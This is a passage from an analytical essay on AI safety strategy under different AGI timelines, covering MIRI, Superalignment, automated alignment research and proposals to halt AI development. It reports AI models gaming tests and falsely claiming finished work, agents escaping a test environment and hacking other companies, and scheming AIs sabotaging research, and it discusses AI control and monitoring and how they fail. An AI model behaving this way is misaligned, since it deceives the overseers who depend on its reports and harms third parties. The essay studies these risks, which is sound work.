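The following spring, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff had reassessed how far off AGI was and now thought shorter timelines more likely, based on four kinds of evidence. AI research was becoming visibly more exciting and better funded, which would attract more talent. AGI was getting more scholarly attention and had become the stated goal of DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's AI laboratory. Groups associated with AGI were showing clearer signs of profitability. DeepMind's program AlphaGo had gone from losing to the worst human professionals at Go to dominating the best within months, without any great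 conceptual advance. MIRI took this as a sign that existing methods met surprisingly few obstacles when developers scaled them up, and that AI needed fewer breakthroughs to rival people in other areas.

MIRI's researchers disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but on average they thought it moderately more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. As a group, they still gave a "medium-to-high" probability to having no AGI by 2035.

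MIRI concluded that if time was short, few important new organisations would appear before AGI, so it should build closer relationships with the existing ones. It also concluded that it should choose research that could produce results in time, and take more seriously the possibility that AGI would resemble current machine learning. It said it had already begun both changes and would now speed them up. Soares handed over much of his management work so that he could do research. MIRI also began hiring software engineers and started some exploratory projects, which it kept private in case publishing the results brought AGI closer.

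The same document contains evidence about the other possible cause, a lack of technical progress. Soares had been predicting each year's progress in five areas on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable), and MIRI scored the results.

| Area | 2015: progress (predicted) | 2016: progress (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning under logical uncertainty and modeling the world from inside it | 5 (3) | 5 (5) |
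| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Trusting successors and self-modifications | 3 (3) | 4 (1) |
| Tolerating errors, including accepting correction | 1 (3) | 1 (3) |
| Specifying what the AI should value | 1 (1) | 2 (3) |

The best results were in the most abstract areas. One notable result, "logical induction", shows how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved. MIRI made little progress on problems such as the shutdown button. *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018) says that MIRI had expected significant progress in 2016 on error tolerance and on learning human values, and counts this among several failed predictions. This is MIRI's assessment of its own work, but its admission of failure makes it more credible. The theory was falling behind in the areas closest to practical safety while MIRI still thought it probably had until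 2035 or later.

In its review of 2017, MIRI wrote that its machine-learning agenda had proved less obviously tractable than its other research, and the people working on it left for other projects. MIRI set aside this agenda, the one best suited to short timelines, because it was too hard, and continued with agent foundations.

By December 2017, MIRI had a smaller goal. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) hoped some developer would build a "minimal aligned AGI", with just enough ability to carry out a few scientific and engineering tasks that would end the immediate danger. It no longer described a superintelligence that would look after humanity's whole future. People could take their time over everything else once the immediate danger had ended. The developer would need strong security, trustworthy leadership, a thorough understanding of its own system, and a large enough lead over its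 rivals to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI knew of no project that met all these conditions.

### A faster kind of theory

In November 2018 Soares explained the purpose of the new research, but not its technical details. MIRI was looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. It hoped the alternative would be transparent from the start. Researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell.

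"Haste is essential", Soares wrote, although he was quite unsure when the deadline would fall. The new work was attractive because it scaled better with the number of people. MIRI thought it could now turn the efforts of good engineers from many backgrounds into research progress, which it had not known how to do with agent foundations. Choosing such work is a sensible response to a shorter lead time, because if a serial project is likely to finish too late, a version that more people can work on at once may still be ready.

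However, the new research did not fit well with the evidence that had made MIRI hurry. AlphaGo had shown that current methods went further than expected, and MIRI had concluded that AGI was more likely to resemble them. It then put its largest effort into replacing their foundations. Soares argued that an AGI built on principles like today's would be too opaque to align, however much researchers improved its robustness. Even if that is true, the replacement would also have to become powerful enough for an AGI, and its developers would have to build one before anyone using gradient descent did. Soares said the research did not aim to beat current methods on efficiency or speed of development.

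For a while MIRI was pleased with the work. Soares wrote that none of them expected the work to die soon, and that while doing it he had come across a solution to the original version of the problem of trusting a successor. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) called 2018 "a great year".

Nineteen months after that review, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He wasn't sure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others looked for something new. A lack of money doesn't explain the failure, since MIRI spent just over $7.4 million that year, about four times as much as in 2016.

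### Did shorter forecasts end the plan?

Soares gave timing as part of the reason. He wrote that the work was going too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard the problem was, and that in a field working under a deadline it was better to give up and try something else. But MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) gives a short explanation that mentions only that MIRI had made less concrete progress than it expected.

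The lack of progress did most to end the project, and the deadline determined how soon MIRI gave up. If the research had been going well in 2020, the same deadline would have been a reason to hire more people. If AGI had still seemed fifty years away, MIRI would probably have spent several more years trying to fix the research despite slow progress, since Soares and many others still had some hope in the underlying theory.

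Forecasts had a clearer influence in 2017, but in the opposite direction. They helped start the project that later failed, while work on agent foundations continued. The earlier changes of plan had little to do with forecast dates. MIRI abandoned its first plan around 2003 because Yudkowsky had changed his mind about intelligence and morality, and it turned to mathematics in 2013 because it thought it had done enough recruiting.

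In a 2025 discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, one MIRI employee still called the research push "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee thought agent foundations had been a clear success because many of its ideas had become basic to how the wider field discusses agency. That is one insider's opinion, but it fits the goal of deconfusion. Neither project achieved the older goal of a theory from which someone could build a Friendly AI.

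### A bad plan even if the problem was easy?

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai argues that people could have seen the plan was bad even without knowing how hard the technical problem was. He had argued against the plan since 2004. If he is right, the plan can't be defended as a reasonable gamble on a problem whose difficulty nobody could have known in advance.

A superintelligence that shapes the whole future has to act on some view of what is good, so its builders must settle questions that philosophers have disputed for centuries. Wei Dai thinks Yudkowsky was too confident in his own answers. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013), Dai had asked what could justify a team's belief that it had answered so many philosophical questions correctly, given how past attempts had gone.

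Wei Dai's second argument is that a small, secretive team could not be confident that it had found every serious flaw in its design. A cautious team would therefore never switch the AI on, which makes the plan pointless, and a team that did switch it on would be reckless. He compares this with cryptography, where published security proofs have been found years later to rest on false assumptions, even though the whole field had every incentive to find mistakes. He would be more comfortable with scrutiny by thousands of first-rate researchers over years or decades, but the plan's need for speed and secrecy ruled that out.

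The plan would also have given a few people power over the whole world, which most people would have refused to allow if asked. Finally, he thinks the plan predictably drew others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, into the race and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to be heard.

Some participants in the discussion doubted that MIRI had ever had such a plan. One had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about ten years, and had always understood that they wanted to make technical progress, build a field, and help decision-makers think more clearly. Wei Dai answered that he meant the period before 2013, and cited an old statement that Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" creating Friendly AI. But Dai softened his wording, from an AI that would "take over the world" to one that would be "world-altering".

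The commenter who doubted that more geniuses would help made a stronger argument that everyone already knew the plan was terrible, and its defenders claimed only that the alternatives were worse. In the commenter's view, somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, and even a slow, democratic international project would have to improvise its ethics, would overlook hidden flaws, and would put some people in a position to seize enormous power. The commenter expected such a project to turn out no better than MIRI's, and probably much worse. On this view, the first four objections apply to every way of building a superintelligence.

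Another participant argued that a team can attempt the problem without committing to use the answer. If it solves the problem and checks the solution exhaustively, it can build the AI, and otherwise it builds nothing. MIRI's decision to give up when it lost hope in its research is consistent with this. But it never had a design that looked finished, so nobody knows how cautious it would have been with one.

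How good these replies are depends partly on timing. If a careless rival is a year from building a superintelligence, even a doubtful design from careful people might be the best option left. In 2013 the usual forecasts allowed decades, about as long as the public scrutiny Wei Dai wants would take, so a plan for a small, secret team was much harder to justify then. I think his argument about hidden flaws is the most convincing of the five, because it would hold even if the team's philosophy were right and its members were completely trustworthy.

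The later, smaller plan avoids some of the philosophical problems, but Wei Dai doubts that any limited task would be enough. Participants had mentioned using an AI to destroy the world's advanced computer chips. He pointed out that everyone would start building new ones the next day.

### What remains of the theoretical work

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI supported agent foundations on a smaller scale and did not try to expand the team. After it turned to policy in 2023, it continued some technical research but doubted that this would produce results in time unless policy gave the field more years.

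Soares and Yudkowsky go further than MIRI as a whole. MIRI reported in January 2024 that both think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of ability. They would rather see humans enhanced first, for example by uploading, and leave the theory to those smarter people.

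## What did people who expected AI sooner plan instead?

Even when most forecasts put advanced AI decades away, some researchers asked what they could do if it arrived in 10 or 20 years. They chose work that could begin with existing machines and did not depend on finishing the theory first.

### Starting from existing machines

In November 2016 Paul Christiano argued that alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, should focus on what he called "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI that developers build with existing machine-learning methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He put the chance of this happening at more than 10%. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years.

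His argument addresses Ng's concern that he didn't know how to work productively on such a distant technology. Christiano wrote that if AGI might come from existing methods, researchers may already know what it will look like. They would be missing many details, but he thought this would slow them only a little. Suppose AGI could take four equally likely forms, each needing a completely different safety method. Researchers who knew in advance which form it would take would be at most four times as productive as researchers who had to cover all four. In practice the methods would overlap, so the difference would be smaller.

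He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. On that guess, someone who gives early arrival only a 10% chance should still expect about half the value of their work to come from the early scenario.

Christiano did not claim to have a solution. Developers could imagine training a powerful program to maximise a company's profits, but they had no method for making it do what people want. Some researchers at MIRI thought that aligning such systems was impossible. Christiano replied that nobody had shown this, and that strong evidence of impossibility would also be valuable, because it might persuade AI researchers to look for another approach or to take coordination seriously.

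Five months earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) had listed five problems that were "ready for experimentation today". It illustrated them with a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase to get past it faster. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own camera, an example of "reward hacking", or earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose. It can't ask people about every object before throwing it away. It might experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet, and habits that were safe in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

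The paper avoided discussing superintelligence because its authors thought that led to imprecise speculation. This was good strategy, because a researcher who thought AGI was centuries away could still work on the robot. The problems were not easy, though. The obvious way to protect the vase is to penalize the robot for any change to the room, but then the robot will also try to stop people from changing anything.

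Both plans depended on AGI being developed from machine learning. *Concrete Problems* also depended on the faults of weak systems resembling those of dangerous ones. MIRI's machine-learning agenda (Taylor et al., 2016) explains why safety methods might not carry over from weak systems to dangerous ones. Sometimes a method works only because the system has not yet discovered some fact or thought of some strategy, and the method will fail once the system does.

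The success of language models supported the bet on machine learning. Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), and training on human feedback became standard. He had expected developers to train AGI mainly by rewarding good results. Language models first learn by predicting text, but his approach still applied to them.

*Concrete Problems* predicted the faults well, but researchers have not eliminated them. Reward hacking remains unsolved ten years after researchers could start experimenting on it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted simple test environments from 2017 for today's leading models. The models, which had not been trained on the tasks, regularly earned high visible scores while failing hidden safety goals.

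### Waiting for a warning

In early 2017, about when MIRI revised its forecast, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) reported that Bostrom had begun a project on the options open to the AI safety community if AGI came soon. He could have begun it without expecting AGI soon, as long as he thought it likely enough to prepare for. The institute described the project in part of one sentence and named no options, so this is evidence of concern more than of a plan. In the same months, Ord was at the institute laying the groundwork for *The Precipice*, a much slower project.

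That October, Yudkowsky argued against waiting for a clearer sign before starting work. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thought that people in this situation are mostly afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He expected no equivalent signal for AGI.

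Yudkowsky gave historical reasons for this. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because the experts were wrong, and he admitted that experts had also said "fifty years" and been right. He argued that a technology feels equally distant to an expert in both cases.

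He also thought the signs skeptics were waiting for would come too late. Skeptics said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with current tools, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI impressed them in conversation. At one conference, after a panel of famous researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% to 90% on a test of common-sense reading.

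Five years later, ChatGPT impressed many people in conversation. It worked as an alarm to some extent, since researchers shortened their forecasts and the public became more receptive. But forecasts in 2026 still differ by decades. Yudkowsky had predicted that such disagreement would last almost until AGI arrived. He also allowed that people might start calling AGI 10 or 15 years away shortly before it came, so his prediction is hard to test until then. His advice to start early was sound anyway, because anyone who waited for ChatGPT lost five years.

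### Having AI do the safety research

By 2023 AI was capable enough that using it to do research seemed a plausible new way to fit more work into a short time. On 5 July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company thought superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and said it had no way to control one. Training on human feedback works only while people can judge what the AI has done, and they would not be able to judge the work of an AI much smarter than themselves.

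The team's goal was therefore a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which it could then run on vast amounts of computing power. To make the first one safe, the team would use other AI systems to help people evaluate its work and to search for dangerous behavior. The team would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its tests could catch them. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said he had no idea how to align a superintelligence. But he thought his team only needed to align the next generation of AI, a much easier problem.

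This is Salamon's upload plan with AI researchers instead of emulated humans. In both plans, a developer copies its researchers and runs them fast, as in her example of 4,000 years of thinking in four. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that thousands of automated researchers running in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which each automated researcher cost about $22 an hour, compared with the estimated $40,000 an hour for an emulation.

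But an emulation would start with a known person's values, whereas developers can't say with confidence what goals a language model has learned in training. Running more copies in parallel also does little to speed up work that has to be done in sequence.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to this amount. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had specified whether the promise meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or almost everything in the last year. Sutskever, the team's most powerful advocate, voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and played no part in directing the team after Altman returned.

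In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people ten months into its planned four years. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked him and said that safety required rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, with more emphasis on models under development than on theories about future ones. In these statements, none of the three blamed a change in forecasts or a failed experiment. The plan needed chips that OpenAI could use for other things, and OpenAI did not give them up.

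OpenAI kept pursuing the idea after the team was gone. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) lists building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" first among the company's main goals. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had already built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for the full researcher by March 2028. The goal is broader than it was in 2023. An automated AI researcher can also make AI more powerful, so it may bring the danger closer even as it works on alignment.

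### Can anyone trust the first one?

Using AI to solve alignment is risky if the AI is itself misaligned. If the first automated researcher is "scheming", meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal, it can sabotage the research and pass its goals on to its successors. Yudkowsky had raised a related doubt about Christiano's proposals. He thought that an AI trained to behave in some way would mostly do so, but with many strange exceptions, and that a large system built from such AIs may not behave as intended.

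Supporters of the plan reply that the first AI researcher would be only about as capable as a person, so people could still test it and check much of its work. If each generation is only slightly more capable than the last, it should be able to align the next one. Developers can also use an approach called AI control, in which they assume the AI is scheming and restrict and monitor it so closely that it can do useful work with little chance to cause harm.

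Some evidence suggests that automated researchers can do useful work. In an Anthropic experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one, much as humans may have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. Two human researchers spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability. Nine copies of Anthropic's AI model Claude then worked for five more days and closed 97% of it. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* points out that the improvement did not carry over to a production model.

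In a later test, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AIs working as researchers looked for ways to fix known faults such as deception and flattery. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced humans, but each human had at most eight hours and a single attempt, while the AIs could keep improving their methods. The test also relied on benchmarks to measure which fixes worked, and much of alignment research has no benchmark that can show this conclusively.

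Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that, because of this difficulty, the plan could end in catastrophe even if the AI is not scheming. Releasing the next AI to find out whether it is safe would be too dangerous, so people have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and they often misjudge what such evidence implies. An AI that has learned to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss.

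Combining the evidence can also easily lead to mistakes. Suppose ten safety tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous AI. The chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million if they fail independently, but could be as high as 30% if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. Copies of one model share their training and data, so they are more likely than separate groups of humans to make the same mistake.

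Models already produce misleading work, though people can still catch much of it. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time.

Moving in small steps does not solve this problem, because developers could accept a convincing but mistaken safety assessment at any step. Automation may also help capabilities research more than safety research. Developers can easily measure whether a model has become more capable, which lets AI agents improve it by trial and error, but they cannot directly measure whether a very advanced model is aligned. Bowkis and colleagues still see ways to make the plan work, but this first requires training AI to be reliable on tasks that humans judge badly, and they see minimal progress on that so far.

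### Plans for three years or less

At the start of 2025, *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025) asked what an AI company should do if it expected AGI by 2027 and would not accept a delay of more than three months. Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI systems. His median forecast was that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. He thought the existing public plans had far too little detail given the stakes.

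He assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in safety research, law or treaties, and that AGI would be an improved version of existing language models. Under those assumptions, the company had to do at least two things. It had to keep the model secure, because other precautions would do little good if someone stole it or it copied itself elsewhere. It also had to make sure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not successfully scheming. That AI might then do a century's worth of safety research in under a year, and the company could use the results to make its next system safe.

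Current models reason in written text before they answer, and one of Hobbhahn's highest priorities was for developers to keep this text readable and honest, even if that doubled the cost of ordinary use. Automated monitors would check both the reasoning and the AI's actions. If the reasoning became unreadable, the company would fall back on AI control. Hobbhahn compared the plan to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before considering seatbelts or airbags.

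He still wanted some fundamental research but gave it lower priority, because relying on it was "too risky of a bet" when time was short. A plan that Anthropic published on its alignment blog in 2025 also assumes that nobody will work out the theory soon. It argues that existing techniques can probably align early AGI well enough, at least under ideal conditions, without any deep breakthrough, which is almost the opposite of what MIRI had believed.

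One reader observed that Hobbhahn's plan depends almost entirely on the companies. A plan that relied on governments would include showing officials dangerous capabilities, preparing for emergencies, and deciding what the other companies should do if one gets far ahead. The reader thought the American government might react more strongly than people expected, as it had after other sudden shocks.

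The automation that Hobbhahn expected is now well under way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), which Hobbhahn co-wrote, describes how companies are handing their research over to AI agents. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. In August it led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every human workday in mid-August and 5.7 in November. The companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

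People still set research directions and approve releases, but they look at very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Companies have built some of the monitoring that Hobbhahn wanted, but they cannot confirm that the AI now doing much of their research isn't scheming. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to the government how far the handoff has gone.

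Some forecasters with short timelines have turned to plans for slowing AI development. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published "Plan A", which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes as a road map rather than another prediction. The plan sets out how the United States and China could slow down, and Kokotajlo discusses it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

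### If AI comes later

Plans for early arrival can also go wrong if AI takes longer. A delay would harm Christiano's plan the least. If AGI comes from existing methods in 2045, research on those methods will still be useful, and he expected much of it to carry over even if developers needed a major new idea.

Hobbhahn's plan is more fragile. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning will be of little use if later models don't reason in words. His measures were meant to keep people safe until AI could take over the research, which he expected around 2028. If that takes until 2045, the field will have spent years neglecting fundamental research that people could have done. For example, nobody has a good method for combining safety evidence that shares hidden assumptions, and a small group might usefully spend ten years on this.

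Plans for short timelines also depend on particular people. Someone who expects AGI within four years can guess which companies will build it and which politicians will be in office, and can try to win them over. Most of that effort would be wasted if AGI came in 2040. Such relationships can fail even on a short schedule, as when Superalignment lost its main advocate inside OpenAI within months.

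The same mistake can affect careers. Around 2017, some people in the field questioned whether to encourage students to do doctorates in machine learning, because AGI might arrive before they graduated, though recollections differ about how common this worry was. A student who began a six-year doctorate that year anyway would have finished in 2023, when OpenAI was advertising for machine-learning researchers to join Superalignment.

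## Could a halt in AI development supply the missing time?

Hobbhahn accepted that AGI might arrive in 2027 and tried to fit safety work into the time left. Since 2023, MIRI has instead tried to delay AGI. It wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, which would give slow safety plans the decades they were once expected to have.

### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI announced its 2023 change of strategy in January 2024. It had become less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time and more hopeful about persuading governments, because the public had become more receptive after ChatGPT. Later that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, its own and others', had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

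MIRI's main objective became an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. The halt would last until people understood such systems drastically better, had good reason to trust that understanding, and could keep the systems out of malicious or careless hands. MIRI didn't say how many years that would take, but Harlan Stewart, who writes its newsletter, described the aim as putting the brakes on "for a very long time". If governments weren't ready to halt development, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

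MIRI thought efforts to bring about a halt were "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work. One reader of the announcement feared that MIRI would talk people out of technical research without persuading governments. That would be a serious loss if no halt came, although the number of people working on AI safety outside MIRI more than doubled between 2022 and 2025.

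In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. They propose a treaty that would ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the treaty has no end date, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually.

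### Time for smarter people

A halt would give amplification and uploading time to work. During any halt, regulators would struggle to tell when AI development had become safe enough to resume, and these plans might help with that too. MIRI's announcement mentions Soares's suggestion that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and work instead on emulation or human enhancement, where the risks are much lower and success is easier to recognize. Others at MIRI have varying degrees of hope for this.

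Wei Dai's 2011 post had already proposed delaying all significant AI projects until a generation of amplified children had grown up. Yudkowsky's best-known version of this idea appeared on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on predictions. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, he asked what the reason would be if AGI turned out well. The first answer he suggested was that humanity would coordinate worldwide to prevent powerful AGI "for long enough to develop human intelligence augmentation, uploading", or some other way out of humanity's present fragility.

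A reader of MIRI's announcement quoted a halt in AI development as the leading answer in a prediction market at the time. In a copy of the market from July 2025 or later, traders gave that answer 7%, and gave 13% to AI doing "our AI alignment homework". The reader may have been looking at a different version of the market, so this is only weak evidence that the idea of a halt has lost support.

In the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they want to end the race before anyone starts relying on smarter humans. *Why would making humans smarter help?* discusses "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. But *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* says that enhanced humans could never compete with a superintelligence, and that enhancement is "no substitute" for a halt. In Salamon's 2009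 plan, by contrast, fast emulations were supposed to use a developer's lead over its rivals.

### Months on offer, decades needed

By the summer of 2026, many people at the AI companies wanted at least the ability to slow down. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman's reaction: "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". A week later, more than 1,200 employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

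The letter, reproduced in the newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. It explains that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it does not specify how long a slowdown would last.

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He proposed instead that a company be required to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve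 future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself.

If a company had to wait before using a new AI model, the total delay would be fairly small, because its researchers could keep using their previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

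Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Lifland welcomed the proposal but wanted a longer wait. His estimates don't independently confirm those of Gould and Bostock, since both sets come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

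The mathematician Olle Häggström was less polite. He had compared AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have put the proposed speed at 85 km/h.

Other proposals offer much more time. In Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, calls for prohibiting its development until certain conditions are met, with no set end date. Polling by the statement's organisers found 64% support, against 5% for the status quo. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial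 Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI presented at a 2026 conference, contains a draft treaty.

| Proposal | Its own wording on duration or conditions | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | "the option to buy time" | None specified |
| Waiting period (Amodei) | "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" | About 2 to 5 months, by Lifland's estimate |
| Plan A (AI Futures Project) | "delay the creation of superintelligence to 2040" | 10 years |
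| Statement on Superintelligence | "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, plus "strong public buy-in" | Until both conditions hold |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | "potentially decades" | Until the danger has passed |

The slow plans need decades. If strong genetic amplification became possible within five to ten years, the first children would turn 25 between 2057 and 2062. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and he thinks it could come 20 to 50 years later than that. Muehlhauser guessed that the theory of Friendly AI would take 50 to 150 years. Even the faster genetic schedule requires 30 years, about 70 times as long as a five-month delay. Under Plan A, the first amplified children would be three to eight years old when superintelligence arrived.

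This comparison is a little unfair to Amodei, who wants time to study the models that companies already have, not to rescue the slow plans. He thinks these models can teach researchers a lot about alignment. He says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to learn from, and compares working on them to studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". That argument is reasonable for alignment research, but it doesn't apply to amplification or emulation. Three extra years of work on stem cells or brain scanning would have been just as useful however weak the AI of 2023 was.

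### Could anyone enforce it?

Only the open-ended proposals could give the slow plans enough time, and they are the hardest to enforce. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

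The treaty depends on the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues admit that neither is worried enough to sign it yet. They hope both will start with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and go further as their leaders come to understand the danger. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

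Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a strong objection to an American pause that China ignores, but a weaker one to a treaty that binds both countries. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then negotiate a treaty. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. But six months is very little time to negotiate such a treaty.

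Even if both countries signed, a government might continue developing AI in secret. Scher and colleagues reply that frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a few suppliers, and that inspectors and intelligence agencies could look for these chips. They also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the field, few enough to make interviews and whistleblower programmes useful.

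Over several decades, progress in algorithms would be harder to contain than chips. The computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. Ten more years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. A group with 16 chips, the most that the treaty allows outside monitored facilities, could then train an AI that would take about 940,000 of the same chips today. The treaty therefore also restricts research. If the restrictions cut progress to a tenth of its present pace, 30 years would reduce the computation needed by a factor of only 27.

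Nobody knows whether a ban could slow research that much. Some research needs large computers and would slow down anyway, but a single discovery can matter more than years of steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. They think restricting research is normally a bad idea and accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor scientists. But they consider the present race a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

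### A halt that ends too soon

If a halt started in 2027 and collapsed in 2042, the first amplified children would be between five and ten years old on the schedule above when AI companies began racing again. Emulation would also be unfinished if researchers could copy a mouse by then but not a human. Alignment researchers could make much better use of the 15 years, because they could apply partial results to the next AI. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially, though it might not be enough.

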